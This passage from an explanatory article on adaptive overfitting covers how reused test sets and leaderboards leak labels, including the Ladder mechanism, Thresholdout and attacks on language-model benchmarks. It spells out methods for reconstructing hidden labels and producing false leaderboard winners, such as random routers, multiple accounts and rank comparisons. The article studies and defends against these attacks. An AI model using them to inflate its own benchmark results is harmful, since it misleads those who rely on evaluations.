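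The same square appears when calculating how noise affects the boosting attack. The score of a random list has a variance of 1/(4n), all of which carries information about the hidden labels. Noise with standard deviation s adds s² to the variance without adding information, so the weighted vote needs 1 + 4ns² times as many submissions for the same gain. On yes/no labels, the attack gains 5 points after roughly the following number of submissions.

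| Test items | Exact scores | Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 170 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 million |

Making a test set ten times larger allows ten times as many submissions if the scores are exact, and about a hundred times as many if they carry noise. These figures are for one attack, and a better attack might need fewer submissions.

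If the organiser adds noise of the same size as the sampling error, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), participants lose little, but ns² is then 1/4 and the attack needs only twice as many submissions, however large the test is. The number of times the test can be reused grows with n² only if the noise stays the same size as the test grows. The noise then becomes far larger than the sampling error, and participants lose more.

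### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score uses up privacy even when the score is unsurprising. Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues designed for what they call a reusable holdout, avoids much of this waste. It assumes that the analyst can freely explore a training set while the organiser keeps a holdout, which here corresponds to the hidden test set. For each query, the algorithm compares the values on the two sets. The organiser chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and the algorithm runs as follows.

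1. Draw a Laplace random number γ with scale 2σ and set the working threshold to T + γ.
2. When a query arrives, refuse to answer if the budget is used up.
3. Otherwise, draw a new Laplace number η with scale 4σ and check whether the training and holdout values differ by more than the working threshold plus η.
4. If they do not, announce the training value and leave the budget alone.
5. If they do, announce the holdout value plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one and draw a new γ for the working threshold.

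(The paper's introduction describes the noisy answer in step 5 as the training value, but the algorithm itself uses the holdout value.)

With a threshold of 4 points, an analyst whose model scores 71% on the training set and 70% on the holdout will almost always get the answer 71%. The analyst learns only that the training score was about right. A model that scores 90% on the training set and 72% on the holdout has overfitted. In that case the analyst gets an answer near 72%, and the budget falls by one.

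Steps 1 to 4 are an example of the sparse vector technique, a standard tool of differential privacy. The privacy loss grows with the number of answers above a threshold but not with the number below it, because one random threshold is used for a whole run of comparisons. Replacing one holdout item changes each difference by at most 1/n, so if the threshold were 1/n higher, every comparison that came out below it would still do so. A Laplace number with scale 2σ is almost as likely to be 1/n higher, so the whole run keeps nearly the same probability, with a privacy loss of 1/(2σn) however many comparisons it contains. The comparison that exceeds the threshold may need η to be 2/n lower, which adds another 1/(2σn), and the noisy holdout value adds 1/(σn). Each unit of budget therefore adds 2/(σn) to the privacy loss, and the whole procedure is (2B/(σn), 0)-private, as Dwork and colleagues prove.

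With this technique, the total number of queries can be exponential in n, as long as the training value is badly wrong on somewhat fewer than n² of them. Dwork and colleagues also note that the training set only supplies a first guess, and any other guess would do. A contest organiser could ask participants to predict their own scores, then correct only the predictions that are far off.

The boosting attack fails at its first step against this rule. On 10,000 yes/no items, a random list scores 50% on average with a standard deviation of half a point, so a score 4 points away is eight standard deviations from the mean. Unless the noise is large, an attacker who predicts 50% gets the answer "50%" every time and can't pick out the better lists. They can force a noisy answer by predicting a score they know is wrong, but each such answer uses up budget. In an open contest, a single participant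 could exhaust the budget that everyone shares.

### The experiment in *Science*

The same researchers published the method in *Science* on 7 August 2015. They tested it on artificial data in which the variables had no relation to the labels. Each of the 20,000 examples had 10,000 random numbers as variables and a label chosen by coin flip. Half of the examples formed the training set and half the holdout.

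The simulated analyst followed a common procedure. For each variable, the analyst calculated the correlation with the label on the training half and on the holdout half, and kept the variable if the two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation. The analyst then took up to 500 of the kept variables with the strongest training correlations, combined them into a classifier using only the sign of each correlation, and measured the classifier's accuracy on the same holdout.

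With 500 variables, accuracy on the holdout averaged more than 63% over 100 runs, although no classifier can beat 50% on new random labels. Accuracy on the training set was the same, so comparing the two would not have raised suspicion.

The analyst meant the check as a precaution but accidentally carried out a boosting attack with it, and the mathematics of that attack explains the result. A variable made of pure noise passes the check about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 variables pass. Because the analyst selected them for passing, their holdout correlations average 0.015 instead of zero. Over 500 variables, these correlations add up to 7.6, and the sum has a random variation of √500, or 22.4. The classifier is therefore right on the holdout with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), which is 63%.

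When the analyst could access the holdout only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, the overfitting disappeared. A noise variable's correlations with the label in the training and holdout sets typically differ by only 0.014, so the algorithm nearly always returned the training value and revealed almost nothing about the holdout. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables had a real connection with the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the algorithm did not hide real patterns of that strength.

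Thresholdout sacrificed precision. The accuracies it reported could be off by up to 4 points, which would make them useless for ranking contest entries that differ by a few tenths of a point. The experiment also did not test the theorem, because the researchers used less noise than their proof requires, and noise of a different shape. They describe the values in the proof as "not intended for direct application". The experiment shows that the method worked against one careless analyst, but not how it would do against a determined attacker.

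### Limits on any method

Hardt and Ullman, and then Steinke and Ullman, proved that no computationally efficient scoring procedure can guarantee even mild accuracy on many more than n² adaptively chosen queries, as *Climbing a shaky ladder* reports. Their proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve and involve an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data. A contest participant has only a training set, so the proofs do not show that ordinary participants could do as much damage.

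The n² limit that relies on cryptography applies only to efficient procedures. Dwork and colleagues describe procedures that can answer a number of adaptive queries exponential in n, but these take far too long to run and work only when the number of possible examples is limited. If the examples can be arbitrarily complex, the limit holds even with unlimited computing power. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites Steinke and Ullman for a result of this kind: in the worst case, answering k adaptive queries at a fixed accuracy requires on the order of √k test items, which gives the same n² limit without the assumption about cryptography.

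Less is known about smaller numbers of queries. When k is at most n, the best known bound on the error of every answer is of order k^(1/4)/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The ordinary sampling error is 1/√n, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* notes that no one had achieved this for any number of adaptive queries that grows as a power of n. Blum and Hardt avoided the problem by requiring an accurate value only for the best model so far.

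### Are the constants too large?

A scale of n² is of little use for a real test without the constants. Suppose an organiser wants to score 1,000 models and be 95% sure that every announced accuracy is within 5 points of the truth. The theorems require the following numbers of test items.

| Method | Test items required |
|---|---|
| One test set, with all models fixed in advance | 2,100 |
| A fresh test set for each model | 2.1 million |
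| One reused test set, with Laplace noise on every score | 57 million |
| Thresholdout, with a budget of 10 | 69 million |

The first two rows follow from Hoeffding's inequality. The third combines the sharper rule for adding up privacy losses with a version of the transfer theorem, quoted in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, that limits the gap to 18ε. The fourth comes from the main theorem on Thresholdout.

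On these figures the objection is correct. An organiser with 57 million labelled items would do better to split them into a thousand separate tests and use each one once. The number of items needed grows with √k for noisy scores and with k for fresh tests, so noisy scores eventually need fewer, but with these constants that happens only beyond about a million submissions.

The proofs may be far too pessimistic. If the weighted vote were the only attack, about 2,500 items would hold the gain to 5 points over 1,000 submissions, given noise with a standard deviation of 5 points in each score. The figure of 57 million is more than 20,000 times larger, though a better attack or a better proof could narrow the gap. An organiser who picks a noise level in between is assuming that no good attack exists, as Dwork and colleagues did in their experiment.

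### Confidence intervals after a search

Recent work on language models takes a more modest approach, correcting the reported score after a search instead of protecting the test during it. Developers often try many prompts (the instructions given to a model) on the same benchmark questions and report the best score. That score tends to be too high, because the winning prompt usually did well partly by luck. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse and propose a reporting method named SIREN.

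SIREN starts after the search ends. The developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and takes a pool of questions not used in the search. SIREN splits this pool in half at random, weights each prompt according to its score on one half, and calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. It repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.

To obtain a confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each question contributed to the final figure, both directly and through its effect on the candidates' weights. It then gives the questions random weights 2,000 times and measures how much the figure varies. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, intervals based on choosing the top scorer contained the correct value as little as 89.8% of the time. Intervals based on SIREN's gradual weighting of candidates contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

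Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 11 open-weight models and two prompt-search methods. They compared each reported score with a reference value. The best prompt's score on the whole pool exceeded the reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and +0.08 points. SIREN correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 167 of 176 comparisons, while the best prompt's score did so in 109.

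These figures overstate the winner's curse, because the reference value is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, which favors higher-scoring prompts only slightly. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the average of the shortlist, and a developer who deploys the best prompt can expect to do better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the differences mix estimation error with differences between the rules. Another method in their comparison gives a fairer estimate. It picks the top prompt on one half of the pool and scores it on the other, again over ten splits. The winner's score exceeded this estimate by 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of subject and search method, which is probably closer to the true effect of luck.

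SIREN's intervals are narrow enough to use because their guarantee is much weaker than differential privacy's. They are valid only for a shortlist fixed before anyone looks at the evaluation pool. If a developer sees the result, resumes searching and reports on the same pool again, the guarantee no longer applies. It therefore doesn't cover an organiser who has to answer thousands of submissions from one hidden test set.

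*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) is about developers who privately test several variants of a model and submit only the best. Outsiders don't know how many variants were tested, so Yang and Chen calculate how many there could have been without undermining a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies score alike and picking the best of them inflates the lead less. Under the paper's assumptions, 27 related variants can inflate a lead by the same amount as 5 to 19 independent ones.

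Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks with 28,659 questions in total. Of 394 claims that one model was better than the next in the ranking, 391 lacked statistical support even if there had been no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. This weakens one argument against noisy scores, because noise about as large as the sampling error would have obscured differences that the ranking already could not establish. The correction does not extend to adaptive submissions, because it assumes a fixed family of variants and excludes those that a developer creates in response to earlier benchmark scores.

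## Can a scorer stay accurate by announcing only clear improvements?

Contest organisers rarely add noise. Instead, they round the scores and limit how often a team may submit. Rounding barely slows the boosting attack. A submission limit helps, but the attacker's gain falls only with the square root of the limit. Two submissions a day for three months come to 180, enough for the boosting attack to gain 7 points on 3,600 yes/no items. To halve that gain, the organiser would have to allow only one submission every two days. If the organiser scores by log-loss and publishes five decimals, the same 180 submissions could reveal half of the 3,600 labels outright.

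Limits also apply to each team separately, but people share scores freely. The team that probed the LANL earthquake contest took most of its scores from other people's public notebooks.

Blum and Hardt wanted a scoring rule whose accuracy an organiser could calculate in advance, whatever the participants did. No efficient rule can keep every score accurate for many more than n² adaptive submissions, so they asked for less. A leaderboard has to show how good the best model so far is, but not how good each failed attempt was. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the leaderboard principle. Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard error as the largest value, over all submissions t, of

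|R_t − (true accuracy of the best model among the first t)|,

where R_t is the score on the leaderboard after submission t.

### The Ladder, step by step

The Ladder mechanism has one setting, a margin η. For accuracy scores it works as follows.

1. Announce the first submission's score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
2. For each later submission, compute its accuracy on the test set and compare it with the score now on the leaderboard.
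3. If the new accuracy is higher by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and announce it.
4. Otherwise, leave the leaderboard as it is and tell the participant nothing else.

Here is a run of seven submissions with a margin of one percentage point.

| Submission | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy to beat | Leaderboard shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | none | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 71% | 70% |
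| 3 | 71.4% | 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 72% | 71% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 72% | 74% |
| 7 | 74.7% | 75% | 74% |

Submission 4 scored lower than the one before it and submission 5 scored slightly higher, but the participant can't tell them apart. Small improvements still count once they add up. Submissions 2 and 3 each improved on the one before by less than a point, but together they gained at least a full point, so the leaderboard changed.

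Zheng noticed that step 3 doesn't need the margin. Because the leaderboard only shows multiples of η, the organiser can display the best score so far, rounded to the nearest η. The Ladder combines rounding with hiding everything but new records because neither is enough alone. Rounding alone still gives a participant a fresh number for every submission. If the organiser shows only new records but doesn't round them, a participant can change one prediction at a time and see the score move whenever the change was right.

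### Why few announcements mean little overfitting

The proof counts how many different models a participant could ever submit. Suppose a fixed strategy determines each submission from the leaderboard so far. (Any coin flips the strategy uses can be treated as made before the contest.) If the leaderboard shows the same scores at the same times in two contests, the participant makes the same submissions in both. The number of possible leaderboard histories therefore limits the number of possible submissions.

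Under the Ladder, the announced score never falls. With a margin of 5 points, it has 20 possible levels above zero. The full history of announced scores is therefore determined by which submission, if any, first reached each level. With 1,000 submissions, there are at most 1,001²⁰ possible histories, or about 10⁶⁰. Exact scores on a 1,000-item test could form about 10³⁰⁰⁰ histories.

Over every possible course of the contest, then, the participant can submit at most 1,000 × 10⁶⁰ = 10⁶³ different models. The strategy determines this list before the organiser draws the test items, so the ordinary bound for models fixed in advance applies to all of them at once. For N models and n test items, that bound keeps the error ε to the order of √(log N/n), which grows very slowly with N. With 120,000 test items, there is a 95% chance that all 10⁶³ models score within 2.5 points of their true accuracy.

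The leaderboard can be off by a further η, because it hides improvements smaller than the margin. A small margin hides less but allows more levels and so more histories. The logarithm of N is roughly log(kn)/η, which makes ε about √(log(kn)/(ηn)). The sum of ε and η is smallest when the two are of similar size, and this gives Blum and Hardt's error rate, which is of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions k appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error of exact scores can grow with √k. Because of the cube root, however, halving the error takes eight times as many test items, compared with four times as many for an ordinary sample.

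By the theorems in the previous section, scoring 1,000 models to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes 57 million items with noise on every score, or 2.1 million with a fresh test set for each model. The counting argument gives about 190,000 items for the Ladder with a margin of 1.7 points, and about 98,000 for Zheng's version. These smaller test sets guarantee an accurate score only for the best model so far. Handling a million submissions instead of a thousand would only about double their size.

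Most contests are far smaller than this. With the 3,600 public items in Kaggle's photo contest and 1,000 submissions, the guarantee for Blum and Hardt's version allows an error of 19 points even with the best margin, too much to be useful. Zheng estimates that limiting the error to one point takes a million items, leaving out constants and logarithms. Including them raises the number to about 12 million for 1,000 submissions. He doubts that using so many labelled items for scoring is worthwhile, because the organiser could give them to the participants as training data instead.

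### The version that sets its own margin

An organiser may not know which margin will suit a contest, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version that doesn't need a preset margin. It records which items the best submission so far got right and compares each new submission with that record. It announces the new score, exact to one item, if the improvement is larger than s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences.

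On yes/no labels, this means that if the two submissions disagree on d items, the new one must get more than about √d more answers right than the old one. Submissions that disagree on 100 items need a lead of more than 10, while near-copies need a much smaller one. The test resembles a paired t-test at a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt describe its use here as mainly heuristic, because participants choose their submissions adaptively and the rule doesn't correct for repeated testing.

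They replayed the 1,785 submissions from the photo contest through this version. In the private leaderboard's top ten, only sixth and eighth place swapped. In the public top ten, only places five to seven changed order. Significance tests on the private data showed no significant difference between the leader and most of the top ten. The replay is good evidence that the rule does little harm to an honest ranking. It cannot show that the rule prevents overfitting, because this contest had hardly any, with the leading entries generally scoring slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones.

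Blum and Hardt also ran a harder test, the boosting attack, on 4,000 random public labels. They adapted it to the Ladder by having the attacker vote only with lists that had set a new record. The announced score was still no further off than the best of k random lists would be by luck. The attack is weak because new records quickly become rare. A run of 1,000 random lists sets only about seven, even when any improvement counts, which leaves the attacker few lists to vote with.

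But random lists are a poor way to attack this rule. Zheng starts from a list that is half yes and half no, then swaps one yes with one no in each submission. If both changed predictions are right, the lead is 2, which is more than √2, so the rule announces it and the attacker keeps the swap. About a quarter of swaps succeed at first, and the share falls as errors are corrected. With these success rates, the attacker reaches about 75% on 1,000 items after 1,000 submissions, not far below the 79% that the majority vote achieves against exact scores. The counting proof doesn't apply here because it relies on a fixed margin to limit the number of announcements.

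### Adding noise to the Ladder

An attacker who already knows the answers to some easy items can also get around a fixed margin, as Hardt describes in *Climbing a shaky ladder*. The attacker first gets these items wrong on purpose, then, for each new random list, corrects just enough of them to push the score past the next level. The leaderboard moves every time, and the attacker subtracts the easy items to find out how the random part scored. Rounding does not hide this score, because the attacker can correct the easy items one by one and note exactly when the leaderboard moves.

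Each random list uses up enough easy items to raise the score by one margin, so the margin determines how many scores the attacker gets. Suppose the attacker knows 3,000 answers on a 10,000-item yes/no test. With a margin of 1 point, they get 30 scores, and a majority vote over these produces an overfitting gap of about 1.5 points. With a margin of 0.1 points, they get 300 scores and a gap of 4.6 points. The attack takes a great many submissions, most of which leave the leaderboard unchanged, so a submission limit and the Ladder each make up for the other's weakness.

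A margin of η lets the attacker obtain about 1/η scores, enough to produce a gap of about √(1/(ηn)). The counting proof has the same trade-off. Hardt proves that no rule whose announcements stay close to the actual test scores can achieve an error of smaller order than n^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

His Shaky Ladder gets past this limit by adding Laplace noise in three places: to the threshold, to each comparison and to each announced score. It is an application of the sparse vector technique from the previous section. If the noise has size σ, each announcement costs a privacy loss of about 1/(σn). The margin has to be about as large as the noise, so there are at most about 1/σ announcements, and their losses add up to about √(1/σ)/(σn). The gap is of the same order as this total. Setting it equal to σ gives

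σ = n^(−0.4),

which is also the order of the leaderboard error, leaving out logarithms. For a million items, n^(−1/3) is 1 point and n^(−0.4) is 0.4 points.

The constants reverse this ranking at any realistic size. The constants in Hardt's proof would require roughly 150 million test items for an error of 5 points over 1,000 submissions, against 190,000 for the plain Ladder. He notes that he chose the settings to prove the theorem and that they may work badly in practice. In his simulations of the majority attack, much less noise neutralised most of the harm. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of a random list's score, or 1.5 points on a 10,000-item test. With that much noise, the attacker needs about ten times as many submissions for the same gain, so the protection is useful but far from complete.

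Nobody knows whether n^(−0.4) is the best possible rate. Hardt conjectures that n^(−1/2) is achievable, but shows that any improvement would also be a breakthrough in answering arbitrary adaptive queries. With the easy-item trick, an analyst could use the more accurate leaderboard to answer those queries more accurately than any known method can.

### One attacker, many accounts

The simplest way to build a leaderboard for many teams is to run a separate Ladder for each, which assumes that nobody has two accounts. The Ladder always announces the score of an account's first submission, so an attacker who opens a new account for every submission always gets a score. As Zheng points out, the Ladder is then essentially an ordinary leaderboard, and the boosting attack works again.

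Coarse rounding does not stop an attacker with many accounts from reconstructing much of the test set. If a leaderboard rounds scores to the nearest 5 points on 1,000 yes/no items, it shows 50% for about 89% of random answer lists. The attacker ignores those lists and takes a vote among the rest, which are the most informative. After 1,000 accounts, the vote is right on about 75% of the items, compared with 79% when the leaderboard shows exact scores.

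With M accounts, Zheng's version of the counting proof has to describe M staircases instead of one. The error is then of order (M·log k/n)^(1/3), so ten accounts require about ten times as many test items as one for the same accuracy. Honest participants can cause the same problem if they build on each other's published scores, because together they see as many staircases as there are teams.

Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. A new submission then has to beat the score at some place by the margin, whichever account it comes from. The score at each place can only rise, so the counting proof still applies, with places counted instead of accounts. An organiser who shows only the top ten places leaks no more than one who allows ten accounts.

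Exact ranks also leak labels. Zheng describes an attack on a leaderboard that shows only the order of the accounts, not their scores. Account A submits a random list of predictions, and account B submits the same list with one prediction changed. Their order shows which list is better. The attacker then changes another prediction in the better list and submits the result from the lower-ranked account. The change was right if that account overtakes the other, and wrong if it doesn't. The attacker learns roughly one label per submission until the whole list is correct. To prevent this, the leaderboard has to show accounts with nearly equal scores as tied.

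### Many notions of "best"

The Ladder also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as best. Language-model benchmarks often consist of several tasks, and someone who needs a coding assistant will weight them differently from someone who needs a translator. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, published in September 2026, Allouah and Duchi study leaderboards that have to serve all these users. Each model has d scores, one for each criterion. A user can ask for any weighting of the criteria, and the organiser announces only the best score so far under that weighting.

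Suppose three models arrive in turn with these scores on two tasks.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

If the leaderboard ranks models by their average, the third model changes nothing, but for a user who cares only about task 2, it is 30 points better than any earlier model. The organiser has to announce its score to that user, which reveals something about the test set.

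With a single ranking and a margin of about 2 points, the best score can rise at most 48 times. Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each beats all earlier ones by the margin under some permitted weighting. They prove that this capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. For 36 criteria, they construct a sequence of 4,096 profiles with a margin of about 2 points.

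An attacker can use such a sequence to recover the scores that the Ladder would hide. They prepare one random predictor for each profile and build a model whose scores follow the profile, shifted slightly up or down according to how well that predictor happens to do on the test set. The shift is so small that the model still leads under its own weighting, so the announced scores reveal how well each predictor did. In a simulation with 2,000 test items, this attack produced more than four times the error of an attack on a single ranking.

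If the number of criteria stays fixed, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy is of order log k, where k is the number of submissions, as with the plain Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, the number of test items needed rises to order √k, the same as for answering every adaptive query accurately. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. The organiser is much safer if users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, and the adaptivity term in the proof then reaches √k only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

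Announcing less does not avoid the worst case. Allouah and Duchi show that the √k requirement remains even if the organiser names an approximately best model without a score. The attacker submits two models with the same profile, one shifted by the unknown luck of a predictor and the other by a known amount. The attacker learns from the winner which shift is larger, then repeats the comparison with fresh profiles to narrow down the unknown value by binary search.

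### The Frontier Ladder

Their defence extends the Shaky Ladder to several criteria. The organiser keeps a list of retained profiles and does the following for each submission.

1. Compute the model's score on every criterion.
2. Find the permitted weighting under which the model improves most on the retained profiles.
3. Compare this improvement with a threshold, adding noise to the comparison.
4. If it passes, add noise to the model's profile and put it on the list.
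5. Answer the user's request from the list alone.

Step 2 has to consider every permitted weighting, including those nobody has asked for yet. Otherwise the organiser might discard a model that is useless to the current user and have no record of it when the next user asks for the task it excels at.

Frontier capacity limits how many profiles can join the list, and the required number of test items grows with roughly the square root of that limit. The general bound on the capacity is very loose. With five criteria and an accuracy of 5 points, it is 801⁵ profiles, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, so it doesn't restrict any real contest. The method helps only if the true capacity is much smaller, for instance because the organiser permits few weightings. When the capacity is large, Allouah and Duchi recommend adding noise to every answer instead, which requires on the order of √k test items.

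### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

The worst case depends on models with carefully constructed profiles. Allouah and Duchi tested whether real benchmarks are vulnerable by attacking archived results from four of them. The archives include each model's result on each question, so the researchers could score thousands of new submissions without running any model.

The researchers divided each benchmark's questions into three parts. They used a small calibration part to choose two models that tend to fail on different questions, such as Grok 4 and o3 for HELM Capabilities. The attacker then submitted thousands of routers, each of which sends every question to one of the two models according to a random rule fixed in advance. The routers were scored on the second part, the reused test set, and the third part was kept untouched to check the results.

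The attack was tested with two kinds of feedback. Single-score feedback revealed a router's average score only if that score set a new record. Pareto feedback revealed a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. After submitting the last random router, the attacker combined the useful ones by majority vote into a final router, the only submission that depended on earlier feedback. A false winner is a final router that ranks above every real model on the reused questions but not on the untouched ones.

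| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Each percentage comes from 250 trials with different random divisions of the questions. The final router never ranked first on the untouched part, so every first place was false. The attacker needed to see the profiles of both starting models to use the Pareto feedback. The share of trials in which it saw both matches the false-winner rate on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the attack failed only when one profile stayed hidden.

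The amount of feedback explains most of the difference. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed the scores of almost 13,000 random routers per trial, while single-score feedback revealed practically none. On the other three benchmarks, single-score feedback revealed the scores of about two routers per trial, yet more than half of the trials produced a false winner. When the attacker starts near the top, a little luck can be enough to produce a false winner, and on LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard one of the two starting models was already in first place.

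The single-score condition was also weaker than the Ladder, because it announced every new record, however small. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8.4% for the single score but only to 66.8% for Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but very large ones also hid real improvements and made the leaderboard less accurate again.

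The experiment weakens a common explanation for why repeated testing might do little harm. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers who respond only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. This habit protects them much less when each task has its own leader to learn from. But ordinary developers don't submit 32,768 random routers and take a vote, and Allouah and Duchi say they do not know how often normal development runs into the problem. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the gains persist on new questions.

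## How much harm has repeated testing done in practice?

A published score can be too high for several reasons. In deliberate reconstruction, a submitter uses the scores to work out labels or test items, as competitors did in the LANL and Intel & MobileODT contests. In accidental overfitting, an honest developer keeps the changes that raise the score, including some that help only on those particular test items. In selective reporting, a developer tests many models and publishes only the best result. Most of the evidence about ordinary use concerns accidental overfitting, and the measured effects are far smaller than the theoretical worst cases.

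### Public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The private score is a proxy for the score on fresh data, so the public score minus the private score estimates the overfitting gap.

The researchers first plotted each submission's public score against its private score. If overfitting were widespread, public scores would keep rising while private ones stalled. In 33 of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the two rose together and stayed close to equal. The exception was a contest whose organisers had not divided the test set at random.

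They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions, which have probably adapted most to the public part. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, public accuracy overstated private accuracy by about one point. In a speech recognition contest, private accuracy was higher than public accuracy. The contest with the most submissions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public items, and it showed little sign of overfitting even in the top 10%. A single attacker with that many submissions could have used the boosting attack to gain almost 12 points on yes/no labels.

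Roelofs and colleagues did find irregularities with a finer test. For each submission, they calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce such a large difference between the two scores. In the four largest accuracy contests, improbably large differences were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern, since a team's first submission can't have been adapted to earlier scores. However, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable in a contest with 200,000 test items, and submissions built with the same software tend to deviate together.

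Five accuracy contests had large average gaps. One was the contest without a random division. The other four had very little test data: one had 90 public items, two had 100 and 209 private items, and the last had recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

We can learn little about deliberate attacks from these averages. If an attacker inflated 100 of a contest's 10,000 submissions by 40 points each, the average gap would grow by only 0.4 points. The study also left out contests where participants predict quantities, such as LANL's. Kaggle participants also know that the private part decides the prizes, which gives them a reason to guard against overfitting. Developers don't have that reason when a benchmark has no private part.

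Bönisch and Losaria report a larger average gap between public and private scores, 5–10%. Their analysis has not been peer reviewed, and it includes contests in which the data changed between the public and private parts. In the M5 Forecasting contest, for example, many leading teams multiplied their sales forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because they expected sales to rise in June as in earlier years. The trend did not continue, so the wrong forecast worsened their private scores, in addition to any effect of overfitting.

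### A second ImageNet test set

Most academic benchmarks have no private part to compare with, so for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers had tuned models on both for almost ten years. The team followed the original procedures as closely as it could. For ImageNet, it took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check whether each showed the intended object.

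Every model did worse on the new images.

| Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error explains only about one point. The rest must come from overfitting to the old images or from a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

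The ranking of the models suggests that scores fell because the new images were harder, rather than because of overfitting. Later models followed more years of tuning on the same images, so overfitting should have lowered their scores the most. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the original test sets was associated with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set.

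Some of this advantage comes from the accuracy scale, because a classifier that gets 98% right has fewer borderline images to lose. Recht and colleagues allow for this with a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every classifier. On CIFAR-10 it falls by 0.45 for both classifiers in the table. On ImageNet it falls by 0.36 for the best classifier and 0.31 for AlexNet. A fall of 0.31 would have left the best classifier with 73.7% instead of 72.2%, so by this calculation six years of further tuning added at most a point or two of overfitting.

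Small choices in selecting the images had much larger effects than repeated testing. Recht and colleagues assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of images. The sets differed in how many workers had recognised the object in each image.

| Average share of workers who selected the image | Change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
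| 93% | +2.1 points |

The first row is the set they used for the main comparison, because the original images had a similar average of 71%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a bias in this matching to error in measuring each image's share. With only about ten workers per image, a poor photograph sometimes gets a high share by luck. The uncleaned pool contained many poor photographs, so the images that passed were probably harder than their measured shares suggest. This strengthens the case that difficulty caused much of the drop.

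The experiment can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount. Testing for that would require a random part of the original collection that had stayed hidden from the start, and Recht and colleagues didn't know of one.

### Why honest reuse has done so little damage

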